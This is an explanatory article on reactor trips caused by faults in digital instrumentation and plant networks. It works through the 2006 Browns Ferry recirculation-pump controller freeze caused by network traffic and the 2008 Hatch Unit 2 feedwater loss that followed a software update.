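# Reactor shutdowns caused by faults in digital controls and plant networks

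## What is a spurious shutdown, and how can a digital fault cause one?

A nuclear power reactor shuts down quickly when its control rods, which absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction, go into the core. Engineers call this a trip, or a scram. Automatic equipment or the operators can start one. Many trips follow trouble in the reactor or the machinery around it, such as a broken pump. A spurious shutdown starts with a fault in the sensing, control, software or networks while the reactor and its machinery are sound. The Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had one in 2006, as did the Hatch plant in Georgia in 2008. Both involved digital instrumentation and control, meaning the sensors, processors, software and data links that measure and control a plant using digital signals.

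Public knowledge of such events in the United States comes largely from licensee event reports (LERs). Federal rules require a licensee, a company licensed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a reactor, to send the NRC a written report after certain events. According to *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026), LERs cover equipment failures, safety system malfunctions and human errors, often with a fuller narrative than other industry records. A separate rule requires licensees to notify the NRC immediately of some events, and NRC staff compile their public data on scrams from both kinds of report. Any cause given in an LER is the plant owner's own account.

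### A boiling-water reactor in outline

Browns Ferry and Hatch both use boiling-water reactors, in which the water that cools the core also boils there, and the steam drives the turbine. *Boiling Water Reactor (BWR) Systems*, a chapter from an NRC training manual, describes the loop. Water rises through the core and absorbs heat, and part of it turns to steam. The steam passes through separators and dryers, spins the turbine and condenses, and pumps return the water to the reactor vessel as feedwater. Feedwater has to replace the water that leaves as steam, or the water level in the vessel falls and eventually uncovers the fuel.

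A second set of pumps, the recirculation pumps, pushes water through the core faster than it would flow by itself. This allows a higher reactor power, according to the NRC's *Recirculation System* (2011). Each of the two loops has a pump whose speed can vary from about 30% to about 102%. Pump speed also helps to set the power. Faster flow leaves fewer steam bubbles and more liquid water in the core. The liquid slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium efficiently, so power rises. If the pumps slow down, bubbles build up and power drops.

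This effect is partly self-correcting, but when a core has little flow and a fair amount of power, its power can start to oscillate. The NRC's *Reactivity Control Systems* marks a "region of instability" on the chart of power against flow and notes that plants generally may not operate there on purpose. A plant that suddenly loses its recirculation pumps can end up in or near that region within moments, even if every pipe and fuel rod is intact.

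A rise in pressure also collapses some of the bubbles, which raises power, makes more steam and raises the pressure further. Sudden closure of the turbine valves raises the pressure, so the protection equipment trips the reactor as soon as the valves begin to close, without waiting for the pressure to climb.

The fuel keeps producing decay heat after a trip stops the chain reaction. The plant must remove this heat, normally by sending steam directly to the condenser, bypassing the turbine.

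### Control and protection

The control system continually adjusts pumps, valves and the turbine to keep them at their working values. The protection system takes no action during normal operation. It compares measurements with setpoints, the values engineers have fixed in advance for starting an action, and trips the reactor when a measurement passes one. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997), a study sponsored by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, adds that protection equipment does not make gradual adjustments, and that any action it starts runs to completion.

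The protection system is classed as safety-related, so it must meet the strictest rules on design, testing and maintenance. According to the National Research Council, such equipment can cost ten times as much as comparable commercial equipment. The NRC's training manuals put feedwater control, recirculation flow control and turbine pressure control in a different class, "power generation system". Safety analyses usually don't rely on these systems to protect the plant. They assume that control equipment will sometimes upset the plant and that the protection system will respond. The NRC can also impose requirements on control systems, but the equipment most able to disturb a running reactor is mostly subject to the lighter rules.

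The protection and control systems generally share no hardware or software, though some designs let them share sensors. The NRC's *Reactor Protection System* (2008) describes a pressurized-water design that gives each system its own detectors, so that a control failure cannot cut off the readings the protection system needs to respond to it.

Protection equipment is also deliberately biased towards shutting the reactor down. In a boiling-water reactor, electrically powered valves hold air pressure on the scram valves of every control rod. If the electricity or air pressure is lost, springs open the scram valves and high-pressure water drives the rods into the core. The Idaho National Laboratory's *General Electric RPS System Description* describes the same principle in the instruments, where a sensor that loses power produces a trip signal. Treating a sensor without power as a dangerous reading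 is safer but, on its own, makes unneeded trips more likely.

Reactors use voting to guard against single faults. In a two-out-of-four scheme, four channels measure the same quantity and the reactor trips only if at least two of them pass the setpoint, so one faulty channel can neither cause a trip nor prevent one. General Electric's boiling-water reactors mostly use a variant with two pairs of sensors, in which the reactor trips when at least one sensor in each pair passes the setpoint. Both schemes rely on channels failing independently, but in a common-cause failure, one shared cause makes several fail together.

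### One measurement, from sensor to valve

The water level in the vessel is a good measurement to follow, because both systems use it. The NRC's *Process Instrumentation and Control Systems* gives typical values for a General Electric plant, in inches above or below a reference mark on the vessel:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| +56 | Main turbine and feedwater pumps trip |
| +40 | High-level alarm |
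| +37 | Normal operating level |
| +33 | Low-level alarm |
| +12 | Reactor trips |
| −38 | Backup high-pressure cooling starts |
| −132 | Low-pressure emergency cooling starts |

The reactor trips when the water is about 25 inches below its normal level, which is still roughly 14 feet above the top of the fuel. The margin is large by design, so a trip on low level is weak evidence that the fuel came close to harm.

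The sensor compares the weight of a reference column of water with that of the water in the vessel, and a transmitter turns the difference into an electrical signal. Other electronics clean and scale the signal. In a digital system, a converter then turns it into a number, which a processor uses as input to a program.

The program's task depends on the system it serves. In the control system, it compares the level with the value the operators want, and the steam leaving the vessel with the feedwater coming in. If more steam is leaving, the controller calls for more water before the level falls much. Its output goes back through a converter and moves the steam valves on the small turbines that drive the feedwater pumps. In the protection system, the program simply checks whether the level reading is at or below +12. If it is, that channel votes for a trip, and if enough channels agree, power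 to the scram valves goes off.

A fault can enter at any of these steps. For example, a converter may distort a correct sensor signal, or a technician may load the wrong scaling constant into a working processor. Liu and colleagues list the forms that digital failures take: loss of function, incorrect output, delayed response, lost communication, processor lockup, unprompted action, and degraded monitoring. A processor that locks up may keep sending its last value. Because a healthy plant at constant power also produces steady values, the fault can stay hidden until the output fails to respond to a change.

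### From separate wires to shared processors

Older plants did the same job with analogue electronics, in which a continuous voltage or current represents the measurement. *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, which Idaho National Laboratory prepared and the NRC published in 2026, describes the typical layout. Wires run directly from one component to the next, and each circuit handles a single parameter and performs one fixed arithmetic or logic operation. Circuits often share little beyond cable trays and power supplies, so if the circuit for one pump fails, there is no particular reason to expect the next pump's circuit to fail too.

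Digital control systems tend to share hardware, data links and software. Circuit boards near the equipment collect many signals and send them over common data links to common computers. One computer may calculate the commands for several functions, and the same software module may run in several places. This saves wiring and allows better diagnostics, but it also connects equipment that used to be separate. A fault in a shared processor can affect every function it serves, and two controllers on one network can lose contact at the same moment although neither has broken. Even a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs one piece of equipment, is no longer as self-contained as the analogue circuit it replaced once it is connected to the plant network.

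The amount of sharing varies with the design. In the modern layout that the National Research Council illustrates, the control side uses redundant data buses to move information around the plant, but each system, such as feedwater, has its own dedicated module for real-time control. The protection side uses point-to-point links because their timing is more predictable. The manual trip bypasses every microprocessor, so operators can still shut the reactor down if all its computers have stopped.

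Digital equipment introduced new causes of spurious shutdown but also removed some old ones, so these faults do not show that analogue plants were better at staying on line. Analogue electronics drift, meaning that their readings become less accurate as the circuits age, and parts for them have become hard to buy. The National Research Council reports that early microprocessor equipment in nuclear plants reduced unintended trips.

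### False signals and real disturbances

Spurious shutdowns come in two kinds, depending on whether anything had gone wrong in the plant before the reactor tripped.

In a false-signal trip, the protection system acts on a wrong signal while the plant is running normally. Suppose a plant uses two-out-of-four voting, and a technician loads the same wrong scaling constant into two of the four water-level channels. The water is at +37 inches, but both channels read +10, which is low enough to trip the reactor. Two votes are sufficient, so the system inserts the control rods. An independent gauge on the vessel would have shown a normal water level.

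In a control-fault trip, a control fault disturbs the plant and the protection system correctly responds by tripping the reactor. In another invented example, the processor controlling the feedwater pumps locks up while operators are raising power. The pumps stay at their old speed, more steam leaves the vessel than water enters it, and the water level falls from +37 to +12. All four protection channels correctly read +12, and the reactor trips. If the protection system ignored these readings, the level would keep falling.

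Engineers often use "spurious trip" only for trips caused by a false signal. That usage suits someone designing a protection system, because only those trips are errors by that system. For someone asking why a healthy reactor stopped producing electricity, both kinds count, and they need different repairs. Better sensors and better voting in the protection system would have prevented the first hypothetical shutdown but not the second.

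As the table above shows, a very high water level trips the main turbine, to keep water out of its blades. If two of the three instruments for this function wrongly read +56, the turbine trips unnecessarily and its stop valves close quickly. If the reactor is at high power, the protection system then trips it, because the closing valves are about to raise the pressure. This is a control-fault trip even though the chain began with a false signal, because the valves did close and the protection system responded to a true reading. The classification depends on whether the signal that tripped the reactor was true.

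Operators can also trip the plant by hand, and many control-fault shutdowns end that way. According to the NRC's manual, the manual scram buttons are for getting ahead of an imminent automatic trip and following up one that has already happened. Plant procedures may also require a manual trip in some conditions, such as the loss of both recirculation pumps, even though no automatic setpoint has been reached. The operators at Browns Ferry tripped their reactor by hand. A manual trip can be of either kind, depending on whether the operators were responding to a real disturbance or to a wrong display. The NRC counts manual scrams in its performance indicator for unplanned scrams, although some industry representatives have expressed concern about that.

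### Why an unneeded trip matters

The most obvious consequence of a spurious shutdown is lost electricity. The plant in the NRC's manual produces 880 megawatts at full power, so it loses about 21,000 megawatt-hours of output each day it is offline, which other generators have to supply at short notice.

A trip also strains equipment. In any scram, steam bubbles in the core collapse when the rods go in, and the water level drops. Thick metal cools and later reheats unevenly, which strains it. Plants therefore limit the rate of cooling and track it with temperature sensors on the vessel during shutdowns and startups.

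Another risk is that equipment needed after the trip may fail. At Crystal River 3, a pressurized-water reactor in Florida, the turbine once failed to trip after a scram because of a defective spring and a corroded fuse holder, and operators could not trip it by hand. It tripped 14 seconds after the scram, when opening the generator breakers made it overspeed. NRC staff recommended studying such events as a safety issue because a turbine that keeps drawing steam from a shut-down reactor can overcool it. Overcooling can restart the chain reaction or cause thermal shock to the reactor vessel while it is under pressure.

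The rods might fail to go in. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* recounts a debate in which the objective was to limit such accidents to no more than one in 100,000 years across a fleet of 100 reactors, or one in ten million per reactor per year. Some critics put the rate for existing designs as high as one in a thousand. Others thought those designs already beat the objective, and neither side could measure the rate. The expected number of failed trips is roughly the number of demands multiplied by the chance of failure at each, so every needless demand increases it slightly.

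The added risk depends on the kind of shutdown. If the rods fail to move after a false signal, the plant was running normally and may well continue to do so. The same failure is more serious after a control fault has cut off the feedwater, because the reactor then needs the trip. A fault that both upsets the plant and weakens the equipment meant to cope with the upset is worse still. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Identification of common cause initiators in IRS database* treats such faults as a separate category. They are easier to imagine with shared processors and networks than with separate wires, which is one reason for keeping protection separate from control.

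## What happened at Browns Ferry in 2006?

On 19 August 2006, operators at Browns Ferry shut down Unit 3, one of the plant's three reactors, by hand after both of its recirculation pumps stopped. The plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), traced the failure to heavy traffic on an internal data network, which had frozen the small computers that controlled the pumps.

TVA described the event in an LER dated 17 October 2006. The following April, the NRC (2007) issued Information Notice 2007-15 to warn other licensees. The NRC expects licensees to check whether the problem described in an information notice could arise at their own plants, but it does not require them to act or reply.

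### From frozen controllers to a manual trip

Each of Unit 3's two recirculation pumps, 3A and 3B, had a variable frequency drive (VFD), the power electronics that set the speed of the pump's motor. A microprocessor-based controller ran each drive. Both controllers shared an Ethernet network with many other devices in the plant. On 19 August both controllers stopped responding and the reactor lost both pumps.

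The reactor was probably at full power at that moment. Plants report their power to the NRC every morning, and the NRC's *Power Reactor Status Report for August 19, 2006* (2006) lists Unit 3 at 100 percent. The *Power Reactor Status Report for August 20, 2006* (2006) lists it at zero and notes that both recirculation pumps had tripped and that operators had started a manual scram. In a July 2007 letter to Congress, NRC chairman Dale Klein (2007) wrote that the operators shut the reactor down from 40 percent power.

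The fall from 100 to 40 percent power is an inference, because none of these documents gives the power at the instant the pumps stopped. It fits the physics, since a boiling-water reactor's power falls when its recirculation pumps slow down. The operators of the same unit used this effect on purpose ten days later, when hydraulic fluid leaked from the turbine controls. According to TVA's *Licensee Event Report (LER) 50-296/2006-003-00* (2006), they slowed the recirculation pumps to bring power down from 100 to about 78 percent and tripped the reactor two minutes later. Losing both pumps should reduce power much further. The NRC also says that the loss of the pumps left the plant at high power and low flow, which would be an odd description if the operators had already cut power to 40 percent earlier in the day for some unrelated reason.

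Forty percent of full power at Unit 3 is still about 1,380 megawatts of heat. "High power" here means high relative to the flow of water through the core. Because of the risk of oscillation, plant procedures required operators to trip the reactor manually. According to the NRC, the sudden loss of even one pump could create the same problem, and the protection system might then trip the reactor automatically. Neither the notice nor Klein's letter reports any power oscillation. The NRC's stated concern was stability, although IT World Canada reported that the reactor was not recirculating enough water to cool itself properly. Klein wrote that every safety-related system had worked as designed.

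When the operators investigated the loss of the pumps, they found both VFD controllers unresponsive. They switched the control power off and on, reset the controllers and restarted the drives. The controllers then worked again, so their software had probably locked up rather than a part burning out. The NRC does not explain why a frozen controller stopped its pump instead of holding it at its last speed. This would happen if the drive was designed to stop when it lost its controller's signal.

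TVA also discovered that the controller for the condensate demineralizer had failed at the same time. The demineralizer removes impurities from water returning from the condenser to the reactor. Its controller was a programmable logic controller (PLC) with a duplicate to take over if it failed, and was on the same network as the pump controllers.

### How a data storm freezes a controller

Most office networks use Ethernet, in which devices send data in short blocks, called packets or frames, over shared cables. Many frames are addressed to a single device, and the network hardware in other devices can discard them. A broadcast frame goes to every device. The NRC explains that each device must spend time reading and interpreting every broadcast, even one it has no use for. This normally takes little time because there are few broadcasts, but in a data storm there are so many that devices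 respond late or lock up.

The trouble is worst in small controllers, where one processor may handle both the network and the machine. When a frame arrives, the processor interrupts its control calculation, copies the frame into a buffer (a waiting area in memory), works out what kind of message it is and discards it if it is irrelevant. It then resumes the calculation. If frames arrive faster than the processor can clear them, the buffer fills up and the controller loses new frames, including genuine commands. Its control calculation also runs late or stops. Well-written software drops the excess and recovers when traffic falls, but badly written software can corrupt its own memory or wait forever for something that will not come, leaving the controller frozen until someone restarts it.

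Less traffic than a network can carry may be enough to overload a controller on it. The smallest Ethernet frame takes up 672 bits, including the signal that must precede it and the gap that must follow it. A network that carries 10 million bits a second (10 Mbit/s), like the one at Browns Ferry, can therefore deliver at most about 14,880 of these frames a second, or one every 67 microseconds. If a controller needed 100 microseconds to process each frame (an assumed figure, since the NRC does not give the real one), it could handle at most 10,000 frames a second, or about 67 percent of the network's maximum. At the maximum rate, about 4,880 unread frames would pile up every second, filling a 100-frame buffer in about a fiftieth of a second.

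Even this is generous, because it leaves the processor no time to control the pump. If the control calculation takes 30 percent of the processor's time (another invented figure), the controller can clear only 7,000 frames a second and falls behind when traffic reaches about 47 percent of the maximum rate.

The number of frames matters more here than the amount of data. The largest standard frames take about 1,230 microseconds each to send, so a network completely full of them delivers only about 813 a second. If each one still took the controller 100 microseconds to process, the controller would spend 8 percent of its time on them. An engineer who checked only how full the network was could not tell this harmless case from the one that freezes the controller. A faster network would not help. At 100 Mbit/s, frames can arrive ten times as often, so the same controller would saturate at under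 7 percent of the maximum frame rate.

### What the tests established

TVA's staff tested the VFD controllers on site and confirmed that excessive traffic could make them fail. They also found that the existing 10 Mbit/s network could carry enough traffic to cause this failure. NRC staff found these results consistent with industry literature and other test reports on the sensitivity of network devices.

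The tests show that a data storm could have frozen the controllers, but the evidence that one occurred on 19 August is indirect. Two kinds of equipment with different jobs failed at the same time, and both were on the same network. Neither the notice nor Klein's letter cites a recording of the network traffic.

TVA named excessive network traffic as the root cause of the 2006 event, and Klein called the explanation credible. Such traffic accounts for the controllers' condition, the simultaneous failure of the PLC and the test results. A power interruption can also stop both recirculation pumps. According to the Chattanooga Times Free Press' *TVA Browns Ferry nuclear reactor shuts down after pumps fail*, this happened at Unit 3 in May 2014, and the reactor tripped automatically on low water level. But the NRC mentions no electrical disturbance in 2006.

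### Where the traffic came from

TVA could not determine what had produced the traffic. The demineralizer's PLC might have failed first and flooded the network, freezing the pump controllers, or a flood of traffic from another source might have frozen both the PLC and the pump controllers.

There was a precedent for blaming the PLC. The NRC cites a case from commercial process control in which a memory fault made one device transmit continually until others on its network locked up. However, the PLC's vendor indicated that the PLC's failure was likely a symptom of the heavy traffic. The vendor presumably knew the product best, but it also had an obvious interest in the product not being at fault, so its opinion is useful but not conclusive.

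Some of the press blamed the PLC without support from the NRC's notice. The Register's *'Data storm' blamed for nuclear plant shutdown* (2007) says the PLC "appears to be" the device responsible, citing the notice. Two sentences later, it states as fact that a flood of data from the malfunctioning PLC made the pump controllers hang. The notice leaves the source of the traffic open, and its one piece of evidence about this particular PLC suggests it was not the source. IT World Canada correctly reported that the origin of the traffic was unclear.

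Eric Byres, an industrial security specialist who was a consultant on the case, told IT World Canada that he suspected the pump controllers. He said the product, whose manufacturer he would not name, had a known bug that could cause a crash by generating too much network traffic. He knew of at least a dozen incidents involving the same fault, and said it had brought down similar systems in food processing, steel and pulp plants. If he was right, the pump controllers generated the traffic that made both them and the PLC fail. TVA's tests, at least as the NRC describes them, don't test this theory, because they measured how the controllers responded to traffic and not how much they produced.

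The control-system specialist Joe Weiss (2007), in *Network Design and Testing*, suggested that the cause could have been an overloaded network switch, a faulty device or a scan of the network by IT staff, but said the notice did not contain enough detail for a firm judgment. He telephoned about a dozen people over three days, and four of them had seen similar events at non-nuclear plants. Tofino Security's *Case Profile* blames traffic between two different vendors' control products. This account needs some caution because Tofino was selling equipment for dividing control networks into zones, and the profile explains how its product would have helped.

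Dale Peterson, head of the security firm DigitalBond, told The Register that the devices were fragile because manufacturers wrote their own network software to save money and did not test how it handled bad data. He said a scanning program had crashed devices in tests at an electrical substation, even when run in its safe mode. This makes Weiss's suggestion of a network scan more plausible, though nobody has produced evidence of a scan at Browns Ferry that day.

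Theories about the source differ, but in most of them the pump controllers could not handle traffic that their network could carry. That weakness is also the part that TVA confirmed by experiment. According to the NRC, plants can let such weaknesses build up by adding incompatible devices, expanding a network without an overall plan, or failing to preserve the conditions that older devices on it need.

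### Did someone attack the plant?

On 15 May 2007, Bennie Thompson, chair of the House Committee on Homeland Security, and James Langevin, chair of its subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to the NRC with concerns about the unexplained traffic. IT World Canada quoted their argument that without an independent review of the logs, "the assumption that this incident is not an outside attack is unjustifiable". They gave the NRC until 14 June to respond, and Klein's reply is dated 20 July.

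Their first question was whether the NRC had conclusively determined the source of the data storm. The NRC said that it had not, but that it was confident there had been no cyber attack. It said the control network was physically and electrically independent of any network that reached outside the plant, and nobody could access the controllers remotely. The way the failed components were set up, and the way they failed, also suggested that the cause was not external, and reviewers had seen no evidence of outside influence. A TVA spokesman, Terry Johnson, had already told The Register that the network had no connection to the outside. He said it connected a very large number of devices inside the plant, and the traffic appeared to have been more than it could handle.

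This is a good argument against an attack over the internet, but a weaker one against an attack by someone inside the plant or through an infected laptop that a technician had plugged in, since neither needs an outside connection. The reply does not cover those possibilities separately. The committee noted in its questions that the NRC had concluded the pump controllers once had a remote access capability, which had been removed before the incident. The committee asked whether other plants still had controllers that outsiders could reach. Klein replied that all plants had completed security self-assessments in May 2007 and that NRC staff would review them to find out.

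Klein also answered yes when the committee asked whether the NRC would investigate, but he mostly described the agency's usual follow-up. Inspectors stationed at the plant had confirmed that the reactor was shut down and the safety systems had worked, and had passed the details to managers and risk analysts. Inspectors had also reviewed TVA's assessments and corrective actions, and more review would follow as part of routine inspection. In his reply, Klein did not promise the independent examination of logs that Thompson and Langevin wanted.

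An ordinary malfunction remains much more likely than an attack. Byres, Weiss and Peterson all knew of similar failures at other facilities, and Weiss said the two possible causes he proposed were unintentional and had been seen before. An attack would have required someone with access to the internal network, and there is no positive evidence that one occurred.

### Disconnection, then firewalls

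Before restarting Unit 3, TVA disconnected the unit's VFD controllers from the plant network. It did the same at Unit 2, which had kept running at full power and whose controllers had not failed. The controllers could still run the pumps without the network, and a data storm could no longer reach them.

TVA then developed a firewall, a filter that limits which devices can contact a controller and how much traffic gets through. It planned to install one for the VFD controller and one for the demineralizer controller on each unit. In the invented example above, a firewall that let through no more than 1,000 frames a second would keep the controller from spending more than 10 percent of its time on network traffic, however much traffic was on the network.

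These repairs protect the pump controllers from excessive traffic whether it came from the PLC, a switch or a scan. However, an unidentified source may still be on the network, where it can disturb any device without a firewall. If the pump controllers produced the traffic themselves, as Byres theorized, a firewall that limits only what reaches them would do little to protect the rest of the network.

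Weiss also wrote that the firewalls would probably be enough, if his double negative is read literally. He may well have meant the opposite, because he went on to call for guidance on network design, installation and monitoring. He attributed the firewalls to an NRC recommendation, but they were TVA's own corrective action.

A firewall also can't protect a plant from changes its own staff make. On 9 February 2007, less than six months after the data storm, Unit 3 tripped automatically from full power, this time without any excess network traffic. According to the NRC inspectors' report, staff were modifying the software that controls the condensate and demineralizer systems while the reactor was running. The work inadvertently closed off the demineralizers, which cut the flow of water back to the reactor. The water level in the vessel fell until the protection system tripped the reactor.

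The cost of the 2006 shutdown is uncertain. Tofino Security puts it at two days offline and about $600,000 in lost revenue. At a typical efficiency of one third, the reactor's 3,458 megawatts of heat would have produced around 55,000 megawatt-hours of electricity in two days. The estimated loss is therefore roughly $11 per megawatt-hour, which looks low for wholesale electricity. Unit 3 was back at full power by 29 August, when the hydraulic leak forced the operators to trip it again.

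### A real loss of flow

The shutdown of 19 August was a control-fault trip. The pumps had actually stopped, leaving the reactor at high power with low flow. The operators were not responding to a faulty display, and no wrong reading in the protection system started the trip. They followed a procedure written for the loss of recirculation flow, which was the right response whatever had stopped the pumps. The mistake was made earlier, when the controllers were connected to a network that could carry more traffic than they could handle.

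Unit 3 did have a false signal later that night, after the reactor was shut down. According to TVA's account in the NRC's *Event Notification Report for October 6, 2006* (2006), operators had taken the turbine's hydraulic control system out of service to repair a leak. When they put it back at 10:40 p.m., its pressure setting was lower than the reactor pressure, so the system opened the turbine bypass valves to let steam out. The operators recognized the cause and raised the setting, and the valves closed abruptly. The sudden stop in steam flow caused a pressure disturbance in the water-level instruments, and their readings swung far enough to reach a low-level setpoint. The main steam isolation valves closed, as they would for a real loss of water, though the water level had not changed. Built-in time delays kept the same false readings from starting other equipment. TVA reported this as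 an invalid actuation because the condition the signal indicated did not exist.

A year later, Unit 1 tripped on a false signal. As in 2006, the instruments showed too much power for too little flow, but this time the water was still moving. According to the NRC inspection report *Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (2008), a technician noticed a leak on 11 August 2007 at a fitting on the line to a recirculation flow sensor. The fitting came apart during the inspection, and the sensor wrongly indicated low flow. In this part of the protection system, the power level that causes a trip depends on the measured flow, so the reactor, which was at 100 percent power, tripped automatically. The plant had known about the leak for 45 days and had given the repair routine priority.

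## What happened at Hatch in 2008?

On 7 March 2008, Unit 2 at the Hatch plant in Georgia lost its feedwater and tripped automatically from full power. Less than three hours later, the plant's operator told the NRC that the water level in the reactor vessel had fallen. Three months after the trip, the Washington Post reported that a software update on an office computer had started the trouble. People often say that the update wiped some data and the safety systems mistook the gap for a loss of cooling water, but this conflicts with the operator's report that the water level had fallen.

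### Two accounts of the shutdown

Brian Krebs (2008) of the Post wrote in *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* that an engineer from Southern Company, which managed the plant's technology, had installed the update on a computer on the business network. This computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems, and the update was meant to synchronize the data on the two systems. When the computer rebooted, it reset the data on the control system. The safety systems wrongly registered the missing data as a drop in the water reservoirs that cool the fuel, and shut the reactor down. Krebs attributed this account to a report filed with the NRC.

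The NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) includes the operator's notice. Unit 2 tripped at 2:46 p.m., when the water in the vessel had dropped to 3 inches above instrument zero, the reference mark for level readings. The operator blamed a loss of feedwater. The level kept falling after the trip, and at 35 inches below zero, high-pressure coolant injection (HPCI) and reactor core isolation cooling started automatically. Each of these backup systems uses steam from the reactor to drive a pump that sends water into the vessel. The level fell to about 60 inches below zero before they restored it. The top of the fuel is about 150 inches below zero, so about 90 inches (7.5 feet) of water still covered it.

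Most of the plant behaved as it should after a trip. All the control rods went in, no safety relief valves opened, and the decay heat went to the condenser through the turbine bypass valves.

| | Krebs | Operator's notice to the NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 5 June 2008 | 7 March 2008 |
| First cause | Software update and reboot on the business network | Under investigation |
| Cooling water | Safety systems wrongly inferred a drop | Level fell to about −60 inches |
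| Emergency injection | No details | Started at −35 inches |
| Length of shutdown | 48 hours | Not given |

The operator's notice and Krebs's account conflict only on the cooling water and are otherwise complementary. When the operator wrote its notice, it had just assembled a team to find out why the feedwater had stopped, and it did not mention a computer. Krebs describes the computer's role but does not mention the feedwater.

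Feedwater problems started 37 percent of all reactor scrams in 2007, up from a usual 15 to 25 percent, according to the NRC's *Negative Trend and Recurring Events Involving Feedwater Systems*. Faulty valves and poor maintenance were common causes. A loss of feedwater therefore does not by itself suggest a software fault, and the link between the update and the lost feedwater rests on Krebs's account. His account is probably well informed. Plant operators have 60 days to send the NRC a licensee event report, so the one for Hatch was due in early May, and Krebs was most likely citing it in June. Southern Company's spokeswoman, Carrie Phillips, also discussed the update with him as the cause of the shutdown.

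### Did the vessel really lose water?

The operator classified the start of the backup systems as a "valid" actuation, meaning the water really was low. TVA had reported the false low-level readings at Browns Ferry in 2006 as an invalid actuation.

The readings also changed as they would if the vessel were losing water. Missing data would probably make a reading jump to a fixed value and stay there. At Hatch the reading fell past 3 inches above zero, then 35 inches below, and began to rise at about 60 below, after two pumps had started adding water. If the vessel had been at its normal level all along, those pumps would have been overfilling it.

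The water level drops after any scram because the steam bubbles in the core collapse, and this drop can be large. In 2005, according to the NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (2005), operators scrammed Unit 2 by hand because of a leaking condenser tube, and the collapse of the bubbles alone lowered the water far enough to set off a second scram signal. So some of the fall to 60 inches below zero in 2008 probably had nothing to do with feedwater, and a low reading after the trip would be weak evidence of a feedwater problem on its own. But the bubbles collapse because the rods go in, so this effect can't explain why the level had already fallen to the setpoint before the rods moved.

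A loss of feedwater easily explains that. At full power, a reactor of this type and size boils off roughly 1.5 tonnes of water a second. Once the feedwater stops, the level in a vessel about 18 feet across falls by 3 or 4 inches a second. From a typical normal level of 37 inches above zero, the water would reach the trip setpoint in about ten seconds. These figures are rough, and the operator reported no timings, but they show why the protection system, rather than a person, shut the reactor down.

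The protection system responded correctly to a true reading of low water, which makes this a control-fault trip. The popular summary is therefore wrong about the trip itself. Blocking the trip as a false alarm would have left the reactor boiling off water at full power with nothing replacing it.

### How missing data could stop the feedwater

Synchronization software keeps two copies of the same data identical. A business computer that only monitors a control system needs just one-way copying. The control system sends its latest values, and if the business computer loses them, the next set replaces them. Two-way synchronization also copies changes from the business computer to the control system. Suppose the control system holds a tank level of 70 percent and a valve position of 55 percent, and the business computer reboots with zeros for both. If the software treats the zeros as the newest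 data, it writes them over the working values in the control system.

This is a plausible reading of Krebs's account, which gives less detail. Phillips said only that rebooting the business computer forced a similar reset in the control system machine. That could mean blank data overwrote good data, as in the example, or that the control machine itself restarted and lost its data.

The harm from losing a measurement depends on how the control program handles the loss. Many programs keep each measurement in a fixed place in memory, and a reset sets that place to zero. But zero can also be a real measurement, meaning that a tank is empty or a valve is shut, and the program cannot distinguish the two cases unless its designers provided a way. Analogue instruments often avoid the problem by using a current of 4 milliamps for the lowest reading and 20 for the highest, so a broken wire gives 0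 milliamps, which no real measurement could produce. Digital systems can mark each number as good or bad, but this only helps if the receiving program checks the mark.

Krebs does not say which control system lost its data or how that cut off the feedwater. It may have been the system controlling the condensate demineralizers. The business computer collected chemical data, which would make sense if it was monitoring water treatment, and a software change that closed off the demineralizers had tripped Browns Ferry Unit 3 a year earlier. It may instead have been the system that protects the pumps. Large pumps usually shut off automatically when their water supply seems to be running out, because running dry would damage them, so a false zero for a tank level or an inlet pressure could stop a set of working pumps. This would fit Krebs's phrase "water reservoirs", which is an odd way to describe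 the inside of a reactor vessel.

Both explanations are guesses, but an older event at the same unit shows that the last part of the chain is realistic. According to a *Licensee Event Report* sent to the NRC in 1988, one fuse served a circuit of twelve instruments, including four controllers for the condensate and feedwater systems. When the fuse failed, the controllers were lost, and the condensate booster pumps and reactor feedwater pumps lost their water supply and tripped. The operator called this a design deficiency. No software was involved, and nothing was wrong with the pumps.

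If something similar happened in 2008, Krebs was right that automatic equipment misread missing data, but that equipment was part of the control system. It would have stopped or blocked the feedwater because of the false reading, and the protection system would then have shut down the reactor because of a true one. Krebs's phrase "safety systems" doesn't distinguish between the two. Better level sensors on the vessel would not have prevented the shutdown.

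### What the company knew

Phillips told Krebs that the engineer who installed the update did not know that the software would synchronize data between machines on both networks, or that rebooting one machine would reset the other. To the engineer, this was a routine job on an office computer, with no obvious reason to wait until the reactor was shut down or to warn the control room.

Technicians at the company already knew that some computers on the business and control networks could communicate in both directions. The company had discovered this while looking for cyber vulnerabilities, Phillips said, but "we just had not implemented corrective action" before the shutdown. The person who then changed the software at one end of the connection was outside the group that had identified it as a security weakness. If engineers had been required to check what a computer was connected to before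 updating it, that person might have learned of the connection.

Knowing about the connection might not have been enough to see the danger, because a technician could know that the two machines exchanged data without knowing that the new version of the software would write to the control system after a restart. Krebs does not report whether the company tested the update before installing it.

The NRC's *Human Factors Information System* (2009), an index of human errors found in inspection and event reports, has entries for one LER from Unit 2 in 2008. NRC staff coded it for failure to properly classify or prioritize a problem, inadequate evaluation and failure to act. These codes closely resemble Phillips's description, but the index does not name the event, and the same codes could apply to the trouble the unit was having with its HPCI pump.

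After the shutdown, engineers physically removed all network connections between the affected servers. This was more drastic than the firewalls TVA planned for Browns Ferry, but it is easier to be sure that it works, since rebooting one computer cannot reset another that it isn't connected to. However, it also cuts off the business computer's supply of data, which a one-way link would have preserved.

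The NRC does not seem to have publicly faulted the plant over the software update. Neither its August 2008 list of inspection findings for Unit 2 nor its *Hatch 2 3Q/2008 Plant Inspection Findings* (2008), last updated in November, has a finding about the update or the trip of 7 March. The August list does include an earlier reactor scram, which the NRC blamed on inadequate work instructions. Workers had calibrated a recorder on the main generator while the generator was running, which made the turbine's power appear not to match the electrical load, and the reactor tripped. But the NRC keeps some security findings off these lists to avoid helping attackers, and a finding about a link between business and control networks might be one of them.

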